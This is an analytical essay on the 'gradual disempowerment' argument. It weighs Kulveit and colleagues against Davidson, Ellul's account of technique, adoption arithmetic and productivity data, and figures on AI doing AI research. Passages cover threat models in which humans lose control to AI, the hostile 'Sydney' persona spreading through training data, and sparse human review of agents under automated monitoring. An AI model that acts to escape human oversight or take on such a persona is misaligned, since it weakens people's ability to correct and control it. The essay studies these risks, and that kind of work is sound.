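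Davidson asked the authors why the three systems, which start out fairly good for people, wouldn't help keep one another that way. If people keep their wealth, they can use it to maintain their influence over culture and the state. One co-author replied that the feedback could easily go the other way, and feared most that people would come to believe in handing power to AI as fast as possible. Both could be right about the feedback, because it strengthens whatever tendency already exists. But it can't create that tendency, so the argument still rests on the claim that people lose influence when they are no longer needed.

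### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people lose their share of influence but may live well, perhaps better than they do now. In absolute disempowerment, they can no longer secure what they need to live.

Suppose total output grows a thousandfold while the share that goes to people falls from 100 per cent to 1 per cent. People's income is then ten times what it was. They have almost no say in what the economy produces, but many might not complain.

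This comfortable outcome is less stable than it looks, because some necessities are in limited supply. If the price of farmland rises in step with total output, it goes up a thousandfold while people's income goes up only tenfold, so they can afford a hundredth as much land as before. When people compete with AI-run firms for something nobody can make more of, their share of total income matters more than how much they earn. Relative disempowerment could therefore become absolute without any further change in policy. Kulveit and colleagues think this could plausibly end in human extinction, since people need a good deal of the world's resources to live well.

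Kulveit and colleagues think intervention is still possible, but they write that no one, including them, has a "concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process.

### Owners and loyal advisers

Davidson's essay, which he posted with a warning that his notes were very rough, contains the fullest objection to this chain of claims. He accepts that people may stop earning wages, but argues that firms would still have human owners. If AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to the owners of capital, who can have AI invest it for them. If AI systems do earn wages, competition among copies may push those wages down to the cost of running the systems, and governments could tax anything above that. He thinks wealthy people would also keep their influence on culture, because they would be paying for it.

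Davidson then asks how the people at the top could lose control. A few dozen people run the leading governments and AI companies. If their AI systems are loyal and truthful, the systems will warn them that their present course ends in catastrophe, and they will have strong reason to change it. Davidson concludes that the likely result is an extreme concentration of power among a few people. He guesses that a world in which engineers solve the technical problem of alignment but everyone still loses power is about ten times less likely than either this concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

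Davidson accepts most of this argument and rejects only the claim that everyone would lose influence. He agrees that most people could lose theirs while a small elite keeps its own, and he considers it a new insight that this could happen without anyone plotting to seize power. For someone with neither capital nor access to political leaders, the difference between his forecast and the one in "Gradual Disempowerment" may not matter much.

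In the discussion below the essay, Kulveit replied partly by distinguishing two meanings of "alignment". He thinks gradual disempowerment can still happen if an aligned AI system is one that does what its developer wants and handles conflicts tolerably well. He agrees that it can't happen if an aligned system is one that carries out what all humanity would want after full reflection, but he considers this meaning uncommon. Davidson still disagreed under the first meaning, saying he would worry much less about gradual disempowerment than about AI that seeks power.

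Kulveit argued that shares have value only while a state enforces the owner's claim, so people who live on investments depend heavily on the state. Davidson asked why this would be worse than today, when people already rely on the state to protect their property. One co-author answered that a worker who loses her savings can earn more, while a pensioner who loses her pension may starve. This is the most convincing reply on property because it identifies a change that would occur even if the law stayed the same. Duvenaud returned to the possible erosion of property rights in December 2025, on the Future of Life Institute's *How Humans Could Lose Power Without an AI Takeover (with David Duvenaud)*.

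A weaker reply was that most Americans and Canadians could not legally invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, which were then private. Another participant pointed out that the same barrier would keep out most AI systems. The barrier would favour the people who are allowed to invest, which is Davidson's conclusion.

One suggestion was that AI-run firms could blur the line between consumption and business spending. Such a firm might spend all its revenue on chips and data centres every year and record each purchase as a cost. Its shareholders would own an enormous company that never paid them anything. Davidson found the idea interesting, partly because a tax on profits would not apply to this spending. The shareholders could still vote to change the policy, so it would last only if they were inattentive or believed the money would come later.

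Kulveit objected that Davidson treats people's preferences as given, when culture largely forms them. He thinks, for example, that anonymous accounts on X can influence Elon Musk's opinions, although the people who run them have almost no money. Davidson answered that people would own the AI systems that make culture, and that ideas which seriously harmed a person would also reduce that person's influence. Another participant argued that the court of Louis XVI read Voltaire because no royalist was as witty. AI could make witty writing cheap, so a group with 1 per cent of the spending might produce pro-human writing about as engaging as anything its opponents could pay for. Rich and poor causes would then compete more equally than they do now.

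### Who is in charge of an institution

The deepest disagreement is about whether a few dozen people control the leading states and companies. Kulveit thinks the head of an institution is often closer to its servant than its master. His example is His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, the British tax office, which he traces to officials who collected customs in the thirteenth century. Kings could once spend the money these officials collected and had a large say in what they collected. The office still works in the king's name, but he has almost no say in what it does.

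Ellul's remark about recording devices makes a similar point. Kulveit then applies the point to AI. If a government's AI systems are loyal to the state as an institution, the officials above them will eventually approve whatever the systems propose. If the systems are loyal to the president personally, the country has become a dictatorship, which both citizens and officials would resist.

A reader objected that English kings didn't lose their power quietly. Parliament's side beheaded Charles I, and James II lost his throne when he defied Parliament. Later kings gave up the rest of their power peacefully because they knew what could happen if they refused. The AI parallel would then be systems that seize some countries by force while others surrender, which is much closer to the sudden takeover that Kulveit and colleagues set aside. The objection is a good one. The tax office shows that a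 person can keep a title long after losing the power that went with it, but gives little support to the idea that the people losing power fail to notice.

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) gives a more formal account of what happens if people do keep control of AI. The paper models two unequal parties, with α representing how much the stronger cares about the weaker. If AI remains a tool, the stronger party is the people who control it and α is how much they care about everyone else, so the alignment problem applies to them rather than to the AI.

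Owners might still look after everyone else if doing so were cheap. Davidson thinks that keeping everyone now living would cost very little in an economy of that size, provided people limited how many children they had. Duvenaud answers in the 80,000 Hours interview that someone will always have another use for the resources. The same computing and energy might simulate millions of beings who seem kinder and more deserving, and keeping what he calls "legacy" humans could come to look irresponsible. His argument assumes that owners will always want more and that moral opinion will change. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* states the first assumption openly, calling it "insatiable goals", and concedes that it could be false.

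### Advisers for everyone

If the danger is that only the powerful will have loyal AI, one remedy is to give every citizen an AI representative. *Gradual Disempowerment* recommends developing such representatives. In *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement*, Kulveit argues that they would help only a little.

He assumes that companies and states would have AI representatives too, and that those who spend more on computing would get better ones. A person who sues a large company today faces better lawyers, but they are still human, and she may outwit them. If her cheap AI system argues against one that runs on far more computing, he expects hers to lose. He admits that this isn't certain and that researchers know little about how AI systems of unequal power bargain. Companies can also coordinate better, because their AI systems can share information and pursue one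 strategy, while the representatives of a million citizens each follow different instructions.

Kulveit concludes that people need something like a state that aims to empower its citizens. This is a reasonable answer, but it shifts the problem to the state, which he has argued elsewhere will have less reason to care about its citizens. One reader proposed a version that might avoid some of this difficulty, in which the government gives each citizen an equally powerful AI system and these systems debate under fixed rules, like a parliament as large as the population. Supporters would have to set this up while governments still needed their voters.

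### Whether the powerful could agree to stop

Even well-advised leaders might be unable to stop a process that each of them would like to end, though Davidson doubts this. He argues that there are few leading states and AI companies, that governments can regulate companies, and that the leaders would deal with one another repeatedly, which gives each a reason to keep agreements. Truthful AI could also help them negotiate. He adds that a gradual danger leaves time to learn and respond.

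The co-authors who replied to him made three points. Leaders already choose bad advisers and ignore good ones, so better advice may not change much. Leaders who cooperate still have to divide the gains, and there may be no division they all consider fair. And some leaders may knowingly accept a bad bargain, such as a hundred years of wealth and power after which their AI systems do as they please. Once a few accept, the others have to match their short-term strength or stop competing, even if they care about what happens later. This is Ellul's dilemma, except that the winners know what they are giving up and when.

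Davidson became less certain after he tried to build the best version of the paper's case and found it more convincing than he had expected. In that version, about twenty leading AI companies compete, and customers prefer systems that flatter them, so the companies stop offering ones that tell unwelcome truths. He also conceded that AI advisers might warn clearly of mass death but fail to warn enough of a future that is merely much worse than it could have been. He is therefore more confident that leaders would correct a drift toward absolute disempowerment than one toward relative disempowerment. He still complained that the paper never estimates how strong the pressure to compete would be compared with powerful people's wish to stay powerful. The replies gave reasons to expect strong pressure but did not estimate it.

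## Does the more efficient method win without being chosen?

Neither Ellul nor Kulveit and colleagues estimate how strong the pressure to compete is. A method that spreads only because its users outgrow everyone else may take seven years or most of a century to become the usual one, depending on how large an advantage it gives. People with a century to argue about a method have far more opportunity to refuse it. But Ellul doesn't rely on competition alone.

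### Why a firm adopts a method

Suppose a haulage firm is deciding whether to let software plan its drivers' routes. Ellul's account of automatism gives three reasons to expect that it will. An analyst has shown that the software cuts fuel costs by 8 per cent, and nobody can dispute the figure. The directors admire modern methods and would be embarrassed to reject one. If other firms buy the software, they can charge less and take this firm's customers. We can call these reasons calculation, belief and rivalry.

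Kulveit and colleagues' argument doesn't require anyone to calculate which method is more efficient or to believe in efficiency. They write of the pressures to hand work to AI that "those who resist these pressures will eventually be displaced by those who do not". The directors may distrust the software and never read the analyst's report, but as long as another firm uses it and grows faster as a result, software will plan the routes for a growing share of the country's freight. This argument is therefore stronger than Ellul's where there are many competitors. Ellul's covers more cases, since a ministry with no competitors may still believe in efficiency.

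Calculation, belief and rivalry would each produce a different pattern of adoption. Ellul says that whoever decides about a technique no longer acts on "complex and, in some way, human motives". If so, two firms with the same figures should decide alike, and a better method should spread about as fast as news of it. If belief matters most, people should adopt methods before they have results and keep them even when the results disappoint. If rivalry matters most, methods should spread faster where competition is stronger, and firms that refuse them should shrink or close.

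### Competition as a limit on choice

Kulveit and colleagues cite two accounts of how rivalry could shape a whole society. In *On Technological Determinism* (2015), Allan Dafoe argues that economic and military competition constrain what happens on a large scale, even if everyone is free for a while to make uncompetitive choices. A general can keep his cavalry after other armies have bought tanks, and a historian who studies him will find pride, budgets and regimental politics behind the decision. Another historian who compares all the armies of Europe over fifty years will find tanks almost everywhere, and both are right because they are studying different scales.

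Ellul answered the charge of fatalism by saying that individual acts don't show up in the study of large groups. Dafoe's argument supports this reply and adds an explanation it lacked of why those acts don't add up. The general who keeps his horses loses battles or his post, so few later generals make the same choice. How much this limits people depends on how long "for a while" is, and we can't tell from the argument alone whether it means two years or eighty.

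MacInnes and colleagues apply a similar idea to governments in *Anarchy as Architect* (2024). "Anarchy" in international relations means the absence of any authority above states. According to Kulveit and colleagues, the paper argues that competition between states strongly influences how well those states treat their people, because "what is effective becomes mandatory", even if people are worse off for it. An invention that looks beneficial may leave people worse off if it makes unequal states better at competing. An irrigation canal would have this effect if it fed more people but let whoever controlled the sluices tax them heavily, and the resulting kingdom could conquer its freer neighbours.

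The sentence about what becomes mandatory restates the dilemma Ellul sets out on page 84. But MacInnes and colleagues attach a condition that Ellul often drops, so the sentence gives no reason to expect the effective method to win where states face little threat from one another.

### How long displacement takes

Simple arithmetic shows how much a method's spread depends on the strength of the pressure. Let p be the share of an industry's output that comes from firms using the method. The odds, p/(1 − p), are the users' output divided by everyone else's. If users' annual growth factor is r times that of non-users, then after t years the odds are r^t times their starting value.

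A method with 1 per cent of the output has odds of 1 to 99. To reach half the output, it needs odds of 1 to 1, a 99-fold increase that takes ln 99 / ln r years. The table gives the times for three sizes of advantage.

| Users' yearly growth advantage (r) | From 1% to 10% | From 1% to 50% | From 1% to 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 49 years | 94 years | 188 years |
| 1.2 | 13 years | 25 years | 50 years |
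| 2 | 3.5 years | 6.6 years | 13 years |

The firms in the earlier example, which grew by 10 and 15 per cent a year, correspond to an r of about 1.045. At that rate, a method that starts with 1 per cent of the output takes 103 years to reach half. "Eventually" is accurate in that case, but laws, tastes and the industry itself would all change several times first. At an r of 2, a government that took one parliamentary term to notice the problem and another to pass a law would probably be too late.

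The calculation assumes that the advantage stays the same size, which is unlikely. Suppose instead that users start with an r of 1.2 and that the advantage, measured as a logarithm, shrinks by a fifth every year as other firms find their own improvements. The odds are then multiplied by 1.2 to the power 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 and so on. That sum approaches 5, so the odds never grow by more than a factor of 1.2 to the fifth power, or about 2.5. If the method starts with 1 per cent of the output, its share therefore never exceeds 2.5 per cent.

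With AI, the advantage might instead grow as more companies automate. Critch and Russell (2023), whom Kulveit and colleagues also cite, describe a "production web" of automated companies, in which competition leads institutions to automate their work and to prefer dealing with others that have automated, because those close deals faster. A firm that keeps people in its purchasing department might do well while most of its suppliers also employ people, then lose business as the suppliers automate. Early figures for r would then understate the danger, because they would be measured while the advantage was still small.

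Imitation can be much faster than either kind of selection. If users grow no faster than anyone else, but a tenth of the remaining non-users copy them each year, the method goes from 1 per cent to half in about six and a half years. Selection would be that fast only if users grew at twice the rate of everyone else. Most methods that spread within a decade therefore probably spread by imitation, which people decide to do. Whether they decided freely depends on what would have happened to them if they had refused. A firm is freer to refuse if it fears losing customers in ten years than if it expects to lose them within months.

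### Efficient at what?

The arithmetic so far depends on one method giving its users an advantage. Ellul also assumes that one method is already the most efficient before anyone has said what it is for. A disputed case from the history of machine tools shows why this assumption matters.

In *Forces of Production* (1984), the historian David Noble studied how American engineers automated the cutting of metal parts after the Second World War. They had two methods. In record-playback, a skilled machinist made the first part by hand while the machine recorded his movements on tape so it could repeat them. In numerical control, an engineer in an office worked out the movements from a drawing and wrote them as instructions, so the machinist had little to do with the program. Industry developed numerical control and largely dropped record-playback.

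Noble argued that cost doesn't explain the choice, since nobody gave record-playback a fair trial. Managers liked numerical control because it promised to take decisions about the pace and method of work away from machinists, who belonged to strong unions. The US Air Force, which wanted complicated aircraft parts, paid for much of the research and then for installing more than a hundred of the machines in its contractors' factories. The machines often disappointed managers because they broke tools and spoiled parts unless someone who understood metal was standing by, so firms still needed skilled machinists.

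Noble's case is weaker for some curved surfaces, which numerical control could cut but a machinist could hardly produce by hand for the tape to record. The Air Force had a good technical reason to prefer numerical control for those parts. That reason doesn't apply to the many simple parts that ordinary workshops made, and Noble's explanation is more convincing there.

A manager who expects a strike may consider a method efficient if it lets him do without the strikers, even at a higher cost per part. A machinist would probably compare the methods by cost and quality. Ellul could say that control over workers is another kind of efficiency, and he does treat the organization of labour as a technique. But then any method a manager prefers would count as efficient at something. The claim that the efficient method always wins could not be refuted, and it would no longer predict which method will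 win.

The same question arises with the firms Ellul mentions on page 81, which buy patents and leave better machines unused. An engineer would call the new machine more efficient because it makes more goods per hour, but the owner gets a better return by waiting. The patent also prevents selection from starting, because if no firm may use the machine, the odds start at zero and stay there for any value of r.

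Competition can resolve this difficulty because it sets a goal that nobody has to choose. Whatever its managers want, a firm must cover its costs to survive, and a state must avoid conquest. A method is efficient in this sense if it helps the organizations that use it last and grow. MacInnes and colleagues seem to mean something like this by "effective". This definition also explains how numerical control could win at first without being cheaper. The Air Force paid the bills of the contractors who installed it, so they could afford a method that a workshop selling on the open market could not.

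This definition could easily become circular, since any firm that survived would count as efficient. Avoiding that requires measuring efficiency separately, for instance as output per worker, and then checking whether the firms that score well are the ones that survive.

Competition can also favor things that nobody would call efficient. Kulveit and colleagues quote the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who wrote in 2019 that machine learning would increase people's ability to "get what we can measure". A news site that earns money by the click survives by getting clicks, whether or not its readers learn anything. Rivals who get more clicks will force it to follow them. Competition has then set a goal that neither readers nor journalists wanted.

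### Factories that lag and survive

Economists have made roughly this separate measurement for manufacturing. *What Determines Productivity?* (Syverson, 2010) reports that in an average American manufacturing industry, the plant at the 90th percentile of productivity makes 1.92 times as much as the plant at the 10th percentile from the same measured inputs. The industries are narrowly defined, so the plants being compared make fairly similar things. In China and India, the average ratio is over five to one.

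The American data come from the 1977 Census of Manufactures (Syverson 2004), which covered plants in the society Ellul was describing, about a decade after his book came out in English. If calculation settled the choice of method as it settles whether 4 is greater than 3, plants this far behind should have been rare, but they made up a good part of every industry.

Some of the gap may come from how productivity is measured. Productivity here is the output that recorded labour, capital and materials don't explain, and Syverson calls it "a measure of our ignorance". A plant with better-trained workers will look more efficient than its methods make it. So will a plant that charges high prices because it has no rival nearby, since economists usually measure output by revenue. But the gaps were even wider where economists counted physical goods instead, so prices can't be the whole explanation.

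Syverson also reports that in almost every country, period and industry economists have studied, more productive firms are more likely to survive than less productive ones. The shift of business toward them accounts for a substantial part of overall productivity growth. Selection for efficiency is therefore real, and economists measure productivity independently of survival. But selection is slow enough that many inefficient plants are still open at any moment.

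The process is slow partly because productivity leads fade. On average, a plant keeps about 60 to 80 per cent of its lead (measured in logarithms) from one year to the next. If the lead keeps shrinking at that rate, only 8 to 33 per cent of it remains after five years. In the arithmetic above, the fading advantage therefore describes a typical factory better than the constant one does, although a method that many firms share could keep its advantage longer than a single plant does.

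Foster, Grim and colleagues list other reasons why the most productive firm doesn't take over its industry. Profits may not rise in proportion to size, because a firm that wants to sell more may have to cut its prices or pay for longer deliveries. Ready-mixed concrete, for example, starts to set within a couple of hours, so even the best plant in Ohio can't take customers from a poor one in Oregon. Hiring workers and building plants also takes time and money.

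*What Drives Differences in Management?* (Brynjolfsson, Foster and colleagues, 2017) surveyed 32,000 American manufacturing plants about structured management, which includes setting targets, tracking performance and rewarding people who do well. Ellul would have recognized these practices as technique. They varied widely, and 40 per cent of the variation was between plants of the same firm. Lack of competition can't explain that part of the variation, because those plants have the same owner. A head office that could see a better method working in one of its factories had often not brought it to the others.

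The plants may have had good reasons to differ if, for instance, one made standard bolts and another made prototypes. Still, differences in management accounted for about a fifth of the spread in productivity, as much as research and development did and twice as much as information technology. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found evidence that competition helps drive better management. In manufacturing, then, rivalry has more support than calculation as the reason better methods spread. Managers adopt better methods under competitive pressure, and many don't when the pressure is weak, even if the calculation is available to them.

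### Rival states and hopeful armies

States are a harder test because there are few of them and they rarely disappear. In *Technological Change and the International System*, Helen Milner and Sondre Solstad examined how countries adopted new technologies over the past two hundred years. They found that countries adopt them faster when power is less concentrated, meaning that several states are strong enough to threaten one another and none dominates. Changes in concentration came before changes in adoption. Governments' policies to promote new technology were also associated with worries about rising competition.

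This is good evidence for the kind of pressure that Dafoe and Kulveit and colleagues describe. It counts against any version of Ellul in which a method spreads merely because it works, since the same invention worked equally well in quiet periods and dangerous ones. But it doesn't show selection by elimination, because the leaders in the study saw a danger and passed laws in response, and most of their states would have survived for some time if they had done nothing. They acted because they expected to lose otherwise, and they could have been wrong about that.

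Military planners have often been wrong in this way. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes how armed forces have long believed that digital models of the world would save time, labour, lives and money. They borrowed this idea from private companies, which had adopted similar methods under fierce competition. A company that trusts a bad model of its customers finds out within a few months, when sales fall, but an army may not fight a major war for thirty years. It can therefore keep a bad model for much longer, and discover only in war that the system has been responding to faulty data.

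*On Optimism About New Military Technologies*, an article on the American armed forces, helps to explain where such hopes come from. It describes a "can-do" ethos, stories in which technology won earlier wars, and planners who underestimate how long a project will take and notice mainly the evidence that suits them. Ellul's account of belief fits this well. The article also attributes the optimism to the army, navy and air force competing for money and programme managers exaggerating to get it. This cause fits Ellul's account less well.

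The services compete here too, but their competition selects the programme that sounds best to the people who control the budget, years before anyone can tell whether the weapon works. A technique can therefore spread because people believe in it, even if it isn't efficient. Ellul's definition of technique makes this hard to express. Competition can also spread an inefficient technique if it rewards promises.

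### What surveys of AI use can show

The Census Bureau regularly asks American firms whether they use AI. A rising share that say yes could mean that firms that hold out are disappearing, but it could also have other causes, and a made-up example helps to separate them. Suppose the share goes from 20 to 25 per cent in a year. The odds that a firm uses AI rise by a factor of about 1.33, and if they kept rising at that rate, half of all firms would use AI in a little under four more years.

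Elimination could not explain much of such a rise. For the share to go from 20 to 25 per cent only because non-users closed, a quarter of them would have to close within the year. In an ordinary year, roughly one American firm in ten closes for any reason. New firms that used AI from the start might account for some of the rise, but most of it would probably come from existing firms that decided to try it.

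More large companies could adopt AI every year while the share of companies that see any effect on their profits stays the same. It would be harder to find out why they adopt it.

If companies adopted these tools because they had calculated the return, one would expect more companies to profit as more of them invested. Belief would explain the pattern, and so would fear of what rivals might do with the same tools. The explanation could also be more ordinary. Large companies take years to reorganize around a new tool, as they did with electric motors, and the benefit may have gone to customers in lower prices. In that last case, the companies would be where Ellul's dilemma leads, with everyone paying for the technique and nobody gaining an advantage over the others.

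In software too, how efficient a method seems depends on what is measured. A firm's programmers might write three times as much code with AI, while the firm releases a third more programs and customers download no more of them than before. A manager who counts lines of code would call the new method three times as productive. One who counts releases would see a useful improvement, and one who counts downloads would see none.

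Some of the extra code might make existing programs safer or easier to maintain, which download counts would not show. But software firms need users to survive, so the number of users is a better measure of what competition selects for than the amount of code. To find out whether AI is displacing firms that don't use it, researchers would have to check whether those firms are losing users to firms that do.

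### A supplier that refused

A 2026 dispute between the US Defense Department and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, looks at first like a case of a holdout being displaced. The department wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that choose and attack targets without human involvement. When the company would not give way, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products. The department labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, and OpenAI, a competitor, agreed to supply models for classified work. Anthropic challenged the label in court.

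The episode supports part of the argument in "Gradual Disempowerment". A supplier's refusal did little to keep AI out of military work, because another company could provide a similar product within days. Refusal is a weak safeguard wherever close substitutes exist. A state that thinks its rivals accept no limits on military use of AI also has a reason to look for suppliers who impose none.

However, it is a poor example of efficiency selection. Anthropic lost this customer because identifiable officials decided to drop it over the terms of use, not because a rival's model did the work better or more cheaply. Those officials could have decided differently, and a court or a later government could reverse their decision. OpenAI said its own agreement contained similar limits. If those limits hold, the department changed suppliers without getting rid of the restrictions. Losing one customer,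 even a very large one, also did not remove Anthropic from the market.

### Evidence of real displacement

Stronger evidence would come from following firms in one industry for several years and comparing those that adopted AI with those that did not. Their shares of sales matter more than bankruptcies, since a firm can lose influence while making a profit every year. Kulveit and colleagues mention a historical case of this kind, the landed aristocrats of England, who started from a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution.

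Simply comparing firms that use AI with firms that don't would be misleading, because well-run firms tend to adopt new tools early and would probably have grown faster anyway. Researchers would need to find firms that went without AI for reasons unrelated to how well they were run. For example, one state might ban a use of AI that a neighboring state allows, or a supplier might launch its service in one country a year before another. If the firms without access then lost customers to otherwise similar firms that had it, AI would be the likely cause.

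They would also need patience. Suppose adopters and non-adopters each start with half the sales. If r is 1.2, the non-adopters' share falls to 29 per cent in five years, which would be hard to miss. If r is 1.05, it falls only to 44 per cent, and a recession or a change in fashion could easily hide the decline.

Even a clear result would settle only part of the question, because the surveys measure whether firms use AI, while Kulveit and colleagues are mainly concerned with whether people still make the decisions. A firm can use AI everywhere and still have a person approve each important step. To test their claim, researchers would have to compare firms that keep this human review with firms that have dropped it. Firms without review save time and wages but pay for the mistakes a reviewer would have caught. If those mistakes are expensive enough, r is below 1 and competition favours the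 firms that keep people in charge. That could change as AI systems become more reliable, so researchers would have to repeat the comparison with each new generation of models.

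## Does technical progress generate itself?

Calculation, belief and rivalry may explain why firms adopt each new generation of AI models, but they don't explain why new generations keep coming. Ellul explains this by self-augmentation, whereas Kulveit and colleagues largely take progress in AI as given and ask who will adopt the results.

The gradual disempowerment argument doesn't depend on progress generating itself. If thousands of well-paid engineers built systems that could do nearly every job, people would become dispensable just as surely as if the systems had built themselves. The source of progress matters more for what anyone could do about it. Governments and investors can slow progress that depends on budgets by cutting them, but cuts may achieve much less if progress feeds itself.

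Two mechanisms in "Gradual Disempowerment" resemble self-augmentation. One is anticipatory disinvestment, in which firms stop spending money on training people and can put it into developing AI. The other is that companies train new AI systems on data that includes text written by earlier ones. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes took on a volatile, sometimes hostile character that called itself Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about them, and the text became training data. Kulveit and colleagues report that models from other companies, such as Llama 3.1 405B, take on the same character after a few lines of prompting.

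Nobody planned this, so it fits Ellul's idea of growth without intention. But the loop reproduced a character rather than a better method. AI companies also noticed it and now usually modify their public models to keep Sydney from appearing, a fairly decisive human intervention. The history of research offers better evidence on whether progress generates itself.

### Counting scientists

Ellul supports his law of geometric growth partly by saying that the number of scientists and technicians doubled every ten years for a century and a half (p. 87). That makes 15 doublings, or growth by a factor of about 33,000.

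This is hard to believe for the whole period. Even if France had half a million scientists and technicians in 1954, at that growth rate it would have had only about fifteen in 1804. The École Polytechnique, a single engineering school in Paris, took in about 400 students when it opened in 1794.

The historian of science Derek de Solla Price made more careful counts in *Little Science, Big Science* (1963). He found that the doubling time depends on who counts as a scientist. It is about ten years on a loose definition that includes routine work, about fifteen on a stricter one, and close to twenty on one limited to work of very high quality. Over 150 years, doubling every fifteen years gives about 1,000-fold growth, and doubling every twenty gives about 180-fold.

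More recent American figures are close to Price's stricter count. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) divides US spending on creating research, software, books and films by the average earnings of highly educated men, to get the number of researchers the money could have hired. That number rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s, or 4.3 per cent a year, doubling about every sixteen years. At Ellul's rate, it would have grown about 128-fold over seventy years.

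Ellul was therefore right that research effort grew geometrically, though he probably overstated the rate. Price thought such growth had to slow down, because otherwise there would be more scientists than people within about a century. In any case, this growth is odd evidence for self-augmentation, because it was growth in the number of people doing the work.

### What combinations can explain

Ellul's other reason for expecting geometric growth is that people can combine existing techniques. There are n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs of n techniques, but that number alone doesn't produce geometric growth, because growth also depends on how many of the pairs are useful.

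Suppose the number of techniques is to double at every step. With 10 techniques, 10 of the 45 possible pairs must produce something new, or 22 per cent. With 20, it must be 20 of 190 pairs, or about 11 per cent, and with 1,000, it must be 1,000 of 499,500, or 0.2 per cent. The share of pairs that produce something new has to fall by about half at each step, and Ellul gives no reason why it should.

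One possible reason is that nobody has time to try half a million pairs. If each technician can test a few combinations a year, and about the same fraction of tests succeed, the number of discoveries depends on the number of technicians. Techniques will then double every fifteen years if technicians do. The economist Martin Weitzman made a similar argument in "Recombinant Growth" (1998). He concluded that people's ability to work through new ideas limits growth in the long run, since possible ideas are plentiful. The geometric law would then require a growing workforce as well as new combinations.

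### More researchers for the same progress

Bloom and colleagues tested whether progress needs that growing workforce. They define research productivity as the annual percentage rate of progress divided by the number of researchers. If this ratio stays constant, a fixed number of researchers can keep up the same percentage growth forever. That would match Ellul's claim fairly exactly, because the stock of techniques would grow in proportion to its own size with no increase in human effort.

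Their best-known case is Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. That steady growth of around 35 per cent a year lasted for nearly half a century, but it did not sustain itself. The number of researchers needed to keep it going rose more than 18-fold after the early 1970s, and research productivity fell by 6.8 per cent a year.

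We can roughly estimate how chip density would have grown if chip makers had kept their research staff at its early-1970s size, assuming that the difficulty of the next improvement depends only on how dense chips already are. After 42 years, density would have been growing at about 9 per cent a year instead of 35, and chips would have become about a thousand times denser instead of more than two million times. Each advance would still have made another possible, so technique would have kept building on itself, but more slowly every year.

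Research productivity has fallen in other fields as well as in chips. It fell by about 5 per cent a year for the yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat, and at a similar rate for treatments that reduce deaths from cancer and heart disease. It also fell in more than 85 per cent of the individual firms sampled, though the data for firms are poorer.

Ellul could reply that his laws hold for all techniques together, not for each one. Engineers might run out of improvements to steam engines and move on to electric motors. Bloom and colleagues considered this possibility and looked at the whole American economy, where new fields should make up for exhausted ones. Research productivity had still fallen by a factor of 41 since the 1930s. Most of that decline comes from the 23-fold rise in research effort, which did not make the economy's productivity grow any faster. Research productivity did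 rise slightly in the 1990s.

This answer to Ellul relies on a measure of progress for the whole economy, the growth in output that labour and capital don't explain, which misses much of what he calls technique. A better method of propaganda or police surveillance doesn't raise national output. Even if Ellul's law fails for techniques of production, it could therefore still hold for techniques of control, which nobody seems to have a good way of counting.

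Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects to the word "harder" in the title of Bloom and colleagues' paper. It argues that chips are more than 30 million times as dense as in the early 1970s, after 25 doublings, so it is unsurprising that the next doubling takes more researchers. Measured by the number of transistors each researcher adds, productivity has risen enormously. The objection is fair, and Bloom and colleagues concede that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" might have been a more accurate title. But it doesn't support Ellul's view, because his second law predicts exponential growth.

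### Who pays for the researchers

Ellul claims that technique grows almost without decisive human intervention. He might say that a larger workforce doesn't refute this, because although researchers do the work, none of them is indispensable and no one decides where the whole is going. This reply is consistent with what he says about ordinary mechanics and clerks, but it changes the claim from whether technique needs people to whether they steer it.

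The number of researchers depends on budgets, which people decide. Progress in sending people to the Moon, for example, depended on a political decision to pay for it. The American space programme took more than 4 per cent of federal spending in 1966 and about 1 per cent in 1975. The last astronauts left the Moon in 1972, and nobody walked there again for at least fifty years, although engineers knew how to send people.

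Many of the engineers found other work, however, and total research effort in the United States kept growing. Ellul's argument is stronger when applied to this total. Richer economies can afford more research, and competing firms and states have reason to pay for it, so the total may rise steadily even though politicians cancel particular programmes. Progress would then sustain itself through the wealth it creates. But every step would still need more people, each with years of education, and any society has a limited number of people.

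### AI that works on AI

AI could remove that limit, because a company with enough chips can run as many copies of an AI researcher as it likes. The research workforce would then be a product of earlier technique. Price's counts and those of Bloom and colleagues don't show what would happen in that case, because all the researchers in them were human.

In September 2026 Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which includes an index of how much of the company's AI research and development is done by AI. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI, a research group, that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the level called "leads", AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February, but did none of the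 work fully autonomously.

Anthropic compiled these figures about its own product from internal records, including messages between staff, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* adds that the company acknowledges the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work.

Even if the figure is right, it measures who does the work, not how fast it gets done. If the 26 per cent took no time and everything else stayed the same, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. In practice, people use AI for most of the remaining work, so that speeds up too, but it can speed up unevenly. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human code review became the constraint at Anthropic once Claude was writing so much of the code.

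People already check very little of what AI agents do there. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time in August and that automated monitoring covered more than a billion of their decisions. Staff received about 50 of the most serious cases a week. At the level of single steps, the agents come close to working "almost without" human intervention. People still give agents their starting instructions and decide which projects get chips.

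### How strong the loop is

A loop can exist but be too weak to keep itself going. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues work out how strong it would have to be in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). They start from algorithmic efficiency, which rises when a company needs less computing to train a model of a given ability. The computing needed to train a model as capable as GPT-2 has fallen 700-fold since GPT-2 came out in 2019.

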